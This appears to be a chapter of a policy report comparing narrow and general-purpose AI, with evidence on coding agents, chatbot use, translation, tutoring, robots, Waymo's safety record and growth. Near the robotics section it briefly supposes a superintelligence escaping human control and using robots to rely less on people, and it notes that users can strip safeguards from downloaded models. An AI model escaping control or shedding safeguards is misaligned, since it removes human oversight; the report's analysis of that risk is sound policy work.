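In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task on their own.

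With all three, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and most of the increase came with agents. Since autocomplete leaves the developer in charge of every line, the looser policy would clearly allow it, and a strict law might too if developers trained the model only on code.

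Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from commits to releases by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, a single stage of production looks like this:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

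Code and human work both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Software passes through several such stages, and each one reduces the gain further.

A more general and autonomous system might raise that limit by also taking over the reviewing and testing, which would be an advantage over narrow tools and over tool AI that leaves such decisions to people. But the last obstacle may be a lack of demand. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

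*So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new software packages now receive about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. AI can't account for the whole increase, because the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which could be where much of the benefit lies.

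## Everyday services that seem to need general-purpose AI

Programming agents bring in much of the revenue from general-purpose models, but most people use chatbots for other things, such as rewording a letter or finding out what a blood test means. Specialized products have offered some of this help for decades. Whether such products could replace a chatbot depends on what makes a service hard to specialize.

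Four features seem to make an everyday service need general-purpose AI. People may make requests that no developer could list in advance. They may phrase those requests in ordinary language, which the system has to interpret. The answer may draw on knowledge from many fields. The service may also have to act over many steps, for example by comparing flights, buying one and then moving a dinner reservation. The last feature requires an agent, but a general model that only gives answers can handle the other three.

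In the Harvard Gazette (2025), the economist David Deming described a typical request to an AI system, in which a 65-year-old who has hurt his left hamstring asks for some stretches. He asks in ordinary language, and a good answer needs some knowledge of injuries, exercise and aging. If he doesn't like the answer, he can say so and get another. A company could build a stretching app, but its developers would have to anticipate whatever else he might mention, such as a bad knee or a blood thinner. The system can handle the whole exchange without acting on its own.

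### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of chatbot use, analyzed a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work. On his blog, forklightning, Deming puts practical guidance at 28.3% of messages, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, although many programmers use separate coding tools.

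Nobody seems to have sorted messages by the four features, so any shares are rough. They will not add up to 100% because most messages have more than one of the features.

Data on Claude give the best indication of how many requests could be listed in advance. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Perfect specialist tools for all ten would then have covered less than a fifth of conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. With narrow tools, they would have had to find a new product for many of those tasks.

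Writing's 28.1% share is a fair estimate of how often people want help with language itself. That is more informative than counting messages in ordinary language, which include nearly all messages to a chatbot because that is how the product works. Practical guidance, at 28.3%, is probably the best proxy for requests that draw on many fields. Deming considers information-seeking the closest substitute for web search.

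Action over many steps is harder to find in the consumer data. In July 2025, 52% of ChatGPT messages asked for information or advice. Many of the others asked for an output, but a translation or an edited paragraph takes one step. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to request an output or a completed task at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that these figures for individual accounts exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use.

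Agents are already common in offices. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes an analysis of 1.2 million sessions with Anthropic's office agent in May 2026. About half involved business operations or text-based work, such as writing reports and building checklists. For consumers, though, most of the value so far seems to come from general models that answer questions rather than from agents.

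### Translation

Translation made up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages in Deming's breakdown, or roughly 115 million a day. Machine translation began as a specialized product, and research on it helped create general models. The 2017 Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

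General models then overtook the specialized products within about two years. The organizers of WMT, an annual translation competition, subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". A year later, in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote that the era of large language models had arrived. In 2025 professional annotators marked errors in the output of 60 systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in 14 language pairs. The human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs.

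In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) measured the current gap while testing its own translation model. AI judges scored each system out of 100.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | Hy-MT3 (specialized) | Microsoft Translator (specialized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all general tests | 92.1 | 88.5 | 71.1 |
| English to and from 31 widely used languages | 95.2 | 94.8 | 89.1 |
| WMT's 2026 test | 89.5 | 85.6 | 66.5 |

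The established product is only six points behind the general model on widely used languages, but 23 points behind on the competition's harder, document-length texts. The new specialist scores nearly as well as the general model while using far less computing. It also outscored some general models that used more than 30 times as much computing, when those models answered without reasoning first.

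Tencent has an interest in the result, and AI judges can be wrong about its models in particular. In the 2025 competition, automatic scores put an earlier Tencent system first in every language pair except one, but human evaluators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The gap between Hy-MT3 and GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore be wider than it looks.

Specialized translation models still beat general-purpose ones on some tasks. Game developers need a translator to use the same term for the same sword every time and to preserve the formatting codes in the text, because one broken code can crash the game. In Tencent's human evaluation, Hy-MT3 made terminology errors in 0.08% of samples, against 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *In the Blind* (2026), Google's specialized TranslateGemma had the best average score on 11 of 16 language pairs, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. That evidence is weaker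 because it relies on automatic measures. In one case, all three measures gave their best score to a fluent Russian translation when the task was to translate into Kazakh. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a low-cost model from the company Cohere, used an AI judge because two of these measures no longer match human ratings well.

Translation can be specialized even though it involves ordinary language, because the request is always the same and developers have millions of existing translations to train on. The need for broad knowledge is a bigger obstacle to specialization. On difficult texts full of specialist knowledge, Hy-MT3 scored about four points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Hy-MT3's developers suggest that larger models do better on such texts because they can store more facts about the world.

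Machine translation would probably keep most of its value under a strict law, especially if developers could still adapt large language models, which most entrants in the 2025 competition used.

### Tutoring

Tutoring software for one subject is older than chatbots. Cognitive Tutor, a program for school algebra, contains rules for correct steps and common mistakes. When a pupil solving 3x + 6 = 15 writes 3x = 21, the program can recognize that she added 6 instead of subtracting it, and offer a hint. It also estimates whether she has learned each skill. If p is the chance that she already knew it, s the chance of a slip by someone who knows it and g the chance of a lucky guess, then after a correct answer:

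chance she knows it = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Suppose a tutoring program estimates a 40% chance that a student knows a skill. If students who know the skill answer wrongly 10% of the time, and those who don't guess correctly 20% of the time, one correct answer raises the estimate to 75%. The program keeps setting similar problems until the estimate reaches a threshold, often 95%.

Several randomized trials have tested tutors of this general kind. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane, Griffin and colleagues, 2014) compared 147 schools, some using the program and its textbook and the others teaching algebra as usual. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) evaluated an offer of free places for pupils in Delhi at after-school centers with software that adjusted to each child's level.

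Researchers have since tried language models. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) studied an after-school program in Nigeria where pupils practiced English with a GPT-4 chatbot and guidance from teachers. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one lesson from a GPT-4 tutor at home and another in class.

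| Trial | Tutor | Duration | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pane and colleagues | rules for algebra | school year | none in the first year of use; 0.20 in the second, in high schools |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | adaptive exercises | 4.5 months | 0.37 in mathematics, 0.23 in Hindi |
| De Simone and colleagues | language model with teachers | 6 weeks | 0.23 in English |
| Kestin and colleagues | language model | one lesson each way | 0.73 to 1.3 |

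A gain of 0.20 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The Harvard result is much larger, but the students were tested on the lesson they had just finished, and scores on such a test are easier to raise than scores on a year of algebra. In Delhi and Nigeria, the comparison pupils had no after-school program, so part of the gain came from extra teaching time. None of these trials compared a rule-based tutor with a language model on the same pupils, so they don't show which teaches better.

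A general model can also do harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes. Many of them had asked the chatbot for the answers, and when everyone then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practiced without it.

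Other pupils used a version that had teachers' hints for each problem and instructions not to give away the solution. They scored 127% higher on practice problems and about the same as the book group on the exam. These changes removed the harm but didn't measurably improve learning. The Harvard tutor also relied on worked solutions from the instructors. Good results may therefore depend on specialized material even when the model is general. Tutoring and teaching account for 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, more than 260 million a day, but nobody knows how many of those messages help people learn rather than just finish their homework.

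A general model's main advantage in tutoring is that it covers many subjects. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates that an hour of teaching by a rule-based tutor takes 200 to 300 hours to develop. At that rate, a 150-hour course would take one person 15 to 22 years. A publisher could justify the expense for algebra, which millions of pupils take, but probably not for Icelandic grammar. Better authoring software has reduced the cost, and a narrow model trained on one subject might reduce it further. But a pupil who struggles with physics because she doesn't understand a word, or never learned fractions, would still need a tutor that can teach more than physics.

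### A personal assistant

An assistant that books, files and negotiates has all four features. Narrow tools already do many of the individual jobs, such as searching for flights, sorting receipts and finding a free hour in two calendars, but the difficulty is choosing among the tools.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa originally worked as such a bundle. Its software matched each spoken request to one from a fixed set and filled in details such as the city or the date. Outside developers added more than 100,000 "skills", but users generally had to know that a skill existed and how to ask for it. In 2025 Amazon introduced Alexa+, which uses language models to interpret requests and choose among services.

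It is impractical for developers to write rules for every combination of tools. With 20 tools and a job that takes five steps, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Most would be useless, but the developers would have to know which ones make sense for a request like "move my dentist appointment so I can collect my son, but not to a morning when I'm on call". Interpreting that request takes some knowledge of dentists, schools and hospital shifts, so the model that does it has to be general, though it can be fairly small and the tools it calls can all be narrow.

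The assistant needn't have much autonomy. Suppose arranging a weekend away takes 30 steps, of which only three commit the user to anything: paying for the train, booking the hotel and canceling a class. The assistant could do the searching and ask for approval before each of those three. That seems close to the approach in *Keep the Future Human*, where Aguirre wants people to stay closely involved and make key decisions themselves. He also wants everyone to have access to "loyal" assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. A law that strictly allowed only narrow AI would probably prohibit the general models that such assistants need.

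Negotiation is a harder case. A user who has to approve every counteroffer saves little time, so she would want to set a limit, such as $400 for a used bicycle, and let the assistant bargain. The looser rule might restrict this kind of bargaining. The loss to society would be smaller than the loss to her, because most of what she saves on the bicycle is money the seller loses.

### What each rule would cost consumers

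Under a strict law, people would still have translation software, single-subject tutors, search engines and apps with fixed commands. In Deming's figures, information-seeking, translation and programming together make up 30% of ChatGPT messages, and specialized products could plausibly handle most of those. Image and other media tools might cover multimedia messages, which made up another 7.8% in 2026. Editing programs might handle some of the 10.6% of messages that ask for changes to or comments on a user's text. About 50% to 70% of messages would still have no close replacement.

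Message counts are a poor measure of value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued Americans' use of generative AI at $172 billion a year. That figure is a better guide to the loss from a strict ban, because their survey asked about losing all such tools at once. New specialized products would make up for some of that loss.

The looser, tool-AI rule would keep nearly all the explaining, editing, translating and tutoring, since a passive model can do them. It would also allow assistants that stop for approval, though people would spend more time supervising them. Nobody has measured how much of the $172 billion came from agents, but the pattern of consumer use suggests that they accounted for a minority of it.

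Critics of the looser rule can object that a general model becomes an agent with little extra work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) contains some evidence for this. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

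The same data support the reply that governments can limit autonomy at deployment, in the product people use. Even among conversations using the same model family, Sonnet, autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of that difference may reflect who chooses a programming agent. But a company that hosts a model controls which tools the model can call, how many steps it can take before stopping and whether it can spend money. A law could limit each of these without forbidding the model.

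Such limits would be harder to enforce on customers who connect their own software to a hosted model. They could write a program that sends each answer back as the next request, and the host might struggle to distinguish those requests from thousands of separate questions. No host can control a model that people have downloaded. Aguirre accepts that users could probably strip the safeguards from such a model, and he favors strong restrictions on releasing powerful ones. People who now run capable general models on their own computers might then have to use a company's service instead.

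## Robots and self-driving vehicles

A chatbot can't unload a truck or clean a kitchen, but specialized machines already do much of the physical work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

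Electronics and car manufacturers installed nearly half of the world's new robots in 2024, with shares of 24% and 23%, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). Makers of metal products and machinery installed 16%, plastics and chemicals companies 5%, and food companies 4%. Most of the robots move parts from one place to another, often into another machine, and many others weld, assemble or paint.

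The same model of robot arm can weld car doors in one factory and stack boxes in another. But once engineers have set it up, each arm usually repeats one job for years.

### Why short production runs rarely pay

A conventional welding robot can weld car doors without being able to recognize one. A fixture holds each door in the same position, and the robot moves its torch along the same programmed path thousands of times. A camera may correct for small shifts, but the factory removes most of the variation beforehand.

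Setting up a robot arm often costs more than the arm itself. Someone has to design the fixture and gripper, write and test the program, and install fences or sensors to protect workers. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, while an IFR presentation (2025) puts annual sales of robot systems, including software and surrounding equipment, at $50 billion. The two totals may cover different years and kinds of robots, so the three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide.

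Suppose a robot arm costs $50,000, and the gripper, fencing, installation and first program cost another $100,000. The robot handles 200,000 parts a year and saves $1 of labor on each. One company makes a single product for years. Another makes 40 new products a year in runs of 5,000, and each product needs its own fixture, program and tests, which together cost $10,000. The last column of the table covers the case where better software cuts this to $1,000.

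| | One product | 40 products, $10,000 setup each | 40 products, $1,000 setup each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor saved per year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Further setup per year | none | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly gain | $200,000 | −$200,000 | $160,000 |
| Time to recover the $150,000 | 9 months | never | 11 months |

At a setup cost of $10,000 per product, the second company would lose money even if the arm were free. A production run has to exceed 10,000 parts before the labor savings cover that cost.

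Müller thinks small and medium-sized companies often lack the engineering skills to adopt robots, and that the specialist firms that could set them up are quite often the bottleneck. The problem may be easing. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) notes that robots are becoming easier to install, so companies can automate even small production runs. Food companies, whose products vary more than car parts do, installed 42% more robots in 2024 than in 2023, though from a low base.

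### How one model can control many robots

Robot foundation models could reduce setup costs much further. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into motor commands.

Developers usually start with a general model that already connects pictures with words, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many of the recordings come from people steering robots by remote control. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot.

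The model can't simply learn the average of these recordings. If some people reach for a cup from the left and others from the right, the average movement might run straight into it. Physical Intelligence, an American company whose models π0 and π0.5 are common points of comparison, uses a method called flow matching to avoid this. In training, the software blends each recorded movement with random numbers:

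blend = (1 − t) × random numbers + t × recorded movement

Here t varies between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the recorded movement minus the random numbers, which is the direction from noise to a sensible movement. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the software starts from fresh random numbers and the network shifts them in a few small steps until they form a movement that suits the scene. The arm carries out a short stretch of that movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

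The model usually needs some extra training for a new job. LingBot-VLA's developers used 130 demonstrations per task. If each takes two minutes, that is a little over four hours of work, which suggests how the setup cost in the example might fall from $10,000 toward $1,000.

Google DeepMind divides control of a robot between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that moves the robot and a reasoning model that talks to people, plans the steps, checks progress and retries failed steps. The reasoning model can manage tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. A smaller version of the vision-language-action model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

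### How often the robots succeed

Developers often compare their new models with π0.5, so it has been tested on many robots. In *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 65% of attempts at four real tasks, and the new model in 79%. In *LM-X* (2026), which used seven other tasks and four kinds of robot, π0.5 succeeded in 36% of attempts and the new model in 74%, although both had received the same extra training for each task. The researchers had an interest in beating π0.5, but the gap between its two success rates also suggests that a model's success depends heavily on the robot and the task.

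Results vary just as widely between tasks. The model in *RxBrain* (2026) set a table in 97 of 100 attempts but picked up trash in only 68. On a cheap robot arm, the models in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) moved a pen in 70% to 95% of attempts, but none sorted objects by color in more than 10%.

Robots have even more trouble with unfamiliar tasks. In a simulated kitchen, World Dreamer v5-lite completed 81% of simple tasks it had seen in training, 60% of familiar tasks that combined several skills, and 31% of new combinations. New rooms may be less of an obstacle than new tasks. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 and showed it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 homes and similar settings, the model did nearly as well in a new one as a version that had trained there.

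A success rate that sounds high can be too low to make a robot worth buying. Suppose that each failure costs the company with 40 products and $1,000 setups $5 in a worker's time and spoiled parts. At RxBrain's average success rate of 87%, failures would cost $130,000 a year. The yearly gain would drop from $160,000 to $30,000, and the robot would take five years to pay for itself instead of 11 months. A robot that never failed but worked at half speed would take almost two years to pay for itself.

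Failures also accumulate over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, it would finish 98% of the time. So a planner that recognizes mistakes may help more than slightly more reliable movements, though some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried.

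### Demonstrations and paid work

Google DeepMind has demonstrated Gemini Robotics 2 on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot that walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The robot's hands can also tie knots and seal a plastic bag. In the announcement, Parada gives no success rates or comparison with human speed, and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that more than 100 testers have access to the technology, and judges that the robots are still far from tidying a room as easily as a person does. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a later Google model for robots, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the company describes as faster.

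Measured results from paid work are much scarcer. Figure, a Californian company, put humanoid robots to work at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The humanoids moved sheet-metal parts from racks to a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, or roughly one every 50 seconds. This was useful work, but the figures are the company's own. Because the robots did one repetitive job in one place, the deployment is better evidence that humanoids can withstand factory work than that one robot can do many jobs.

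The IFR points out that humanoids will have to match conventional machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs to compete in factories. IFR's *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (September 2025) described true multipurpose humanoids as "far off yet". The Robot Report (January 2026) wrote that companies had struggled to sell home robots other than vacuum cleaners. At the time, the company 1X was planning its first deliveries of a household humanoid for later that year. The robot vacuum cleaner is about as narrow as a robot can be, and it succeeded because floors are flat, the job is the same every day, and a missed patch does little harm.

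### Self-driving cars

Driving is a single job, but a car can't rely on everything being in a fixed position, as a factory robot can. It has to cope with cyclists, roadworks and debris. If a narrow system can drive safely, narrow machines may not need a controlled environment.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, has the most evidence. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The table uses crash rates from that study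 as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | any with an injury | any that a person would typically report to police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The two studies agree closely when both count injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer of these than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). For all reportable crashes, Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but its rate was slightly higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small.

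Waymo's cars do best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. Their advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Many of those 88 are probably the other driver's fault. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

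Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. More seriously, the human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the gap between Waymo and a sober, attentive driver must be smaller. The comparison also covers cities that get little snow. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, too few to compare deaths alone reliably.

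A self-driving system can drive well overall and still mishandle one situation, such as a stopped school bus. In most of the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes red lights, a rule a person can learn from one sentence. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished installing corrected software in November 2025. A year later the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, although Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

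Waymo now uses general AI to help with unusual situations. In December 2025 it described a driving system with two parts. One combines data from cameras, lasers and radar to react quickly. The other, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, helps interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. The car itself runs smaller models that Waymo trains to imitate these large ones. A strict narrow-only law could therefore allow the car but forbid the model that helped train its software, much as it would with Google's flash-flood forecasts. The loss might be modest, because the cars were already much safer than human drivers in IIHS's data, which end in 2024, before Waymo announced this design.

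### Which jobs need a general robot

Waymo needed more than fifteen years and billions of dollars to automate one job. The investment could make sense because Americans drive over 3 trillion miles a year, nearly all of them in much the same way. Narrow machines could plausibly do other common, repetitive jobs, such as long-distance trucking, sorting parcels or picking a major fruit crop, as well as most factory work with long production runs. They are much less suited to home care, repairs or small building jobs, where a worker may do dozens of different things in a day. Robots will probably need something like a foundation model to do that work, and today's models still fail too often.

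A strict law would make such models hard to build, even if it allowed foundation models for a single domain. World Dreamer v5-lite started from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google added robot training to a Gemini model. Developers could try training a model only on images, movements and simple instructions, but it would have to learn from robot data much of what a general model has already learned about cups, stairs and hot pans.

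A motor model can handle many objects and learn to use new bodies, but it lacks the kind of generality that most worries Aguirre and other advocates of tool AI. It can't do research, write malicious software or talk someone into handing over a password. The planner, which Parada calls "our agent", has those abilities and can direct the motor model much as an office agent directs a spreadsheet program. Regulators could treat the two separately. They might allow a motor model in any home but require the planner to choose from a fixed list of jobs, or to ask before starting any other. Nobody could approve every arm movement, but an owner could approve each job, confine the robot to one building and keep a stop button within reach.

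The motor model could still add to the danger from a different AI system. A superintelligence that escaped human control would currently depend on people to run power plants and replace broken computers. Millions of capable robots would reduce that dependence, especially if their owners let them download new planners over the internet. Industrial robots that follow a fixed path beside a conveyor would be far less useful to it because they are hard to adapt to new tasks, which also makes them of little use to a company with short production runs.

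## Economic growth: faster research or broad automation of work

Wages and benefits make up more than half of US national income, so AI that did ordinary jobs, in offices as well as factories, could greatly raise output. Yet the heads of leading AI companies talk mostly about science. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, three of the five ways Amodei's essay says AI could benefit people involve research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. Hassabis of Google DeepMind says AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI may spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but that its effect on science is likely to surpass everything else.

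In their 2025 Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. If they are right, the case for narrow AI is harder to make. Specialized tools can solve bounded research problems, such as predicting a protein's shape, but ordinary work consists of thousands of different jobs, many of them too varied for any single tool.

### What research adds to growth

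Erdil and Barnett start with US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more machines, buildings and software. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. Official statisticians credit private companies' research with 0.2 of those points, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. That makes 0.4 points a year for all research, or about 20% of labor productivity growth.

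Erdil and Barnett compare research with labor by elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. For labor in the United States it is about 0.6, which they think is probably around five times the figure for research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They conclude that the most valuable thing to automate is whatever the economy pays the most for.

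Suppose AI doubled research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.8 points a year. Labor productivity would grow by 2.3% a year instead of 1.9%, and after ten years it would be about 4% higher than otherwise. Suppose instead that AI took over a tenth of all work, and the people who had done it moved to other jobs. The economy would have the equivalent of 11% more labor (1 ÷ 0.9), and output would rise by about 6.5%, since 1.11^0.6 is 1.065. Faster research would take about 16 years to add as much.

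After that, research would be ahead if its contribution stayed doubled. Keeping it doubled might take ever more effort, because ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Automation might also go beyond a tenth of all work. Narrow machines such as driverless trucks could do part of that tenth, but automating a larger share would involve more small and unusual tasks.

### Whether these figures undervalue research

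The estimate of 0.4 points may be too low, because the benefits of research spread to other companies and countries in ways that are hard to trace. Erdil and Barnett reply that labor would still matter more even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity. On that assumption, which Bloom and colleagues made in a 2020 paper, the elasticity for research spending is about 0.3, half the figure for labor. In the example above, faster research would then catch up with automation in about eight years instead of 16.

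Treating capital deepening as separate from research is also questionable, because companies would soon run out of worthwhile things to buy if nobody invented better machines. Standard growth theory therefore credits total factor productivity with much of the investment that follows from it. On that view, research's share of long-run growth is closer to half than to a fifth.

A further objection is that GDP leaves out most of what a cure is worth, especially if the patients have retired. Suppose a cancer treatment each year gave 600,000 Americans an average of ten more years of life. If each of those years is worth $100,000, the benefit is $600 billion a year, or about 2% of US GDP. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about economic growth, so someone who mainly wants cures could accept it and still put research first.

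Research can also compound, especially in AI, where better models can help researchers build even better ones. Erdil and Barnett think this process might have about an even chance of reinforcing itself if it needed only researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and chip factories take time to build. How much a shortage of one input matters depends on how well others can replace it, which also largely determines how much growth narrow tools could deliver.

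### Why the last tasks matter most

Economists call tasks that limit everything else "weak links". Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, an early version of the idea, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though most of the shuttle's other parts worked. Computing has weak links too. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people are not 100 million times more productive than they were in the 1970s, although a desktop computer gives them 100 million times as many transistors.

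Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might otherwise constrain it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built on that work. With equally important tasks, their basic formula amounts to:

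output = (average of [task output]^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and even unlimited output from some of them leaves total output finite. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simpler:

output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ task output)

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI makes each task it automates ten times as productive. Automating all 100 tasks would raise total output from 1 to 10. The table shows how much of that gain partial automation would bring.

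| Tasks automated | Total output if workers stay where they are | Share of the full gain | Share of the full gain if workers can change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 1.82 | 9% | 15% |
| 90 | 5.26 | 47% | 64% |
| 99 | 9.17 | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 100% | 100% |

Automating half the tasks brings much less than half the gain, and the gap widens as AI becomes more powerful. If AI made each automated task 100 times as productive, and workers did not move to other tasks, automating half the tasks would bring only 1% of the full gain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes the same pattern, with growth arriving later when tasks complement one another more strongly.

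*Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's calculation that infinitely productive software would make the US economy only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP.

The right value of σ is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how well capital and labor replace each other, while Erdil and Barnett cite 0.7 for US manufacturing. The closer σ is to 1, the less the remaining tasks hold back output.

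### What the gaps would cost

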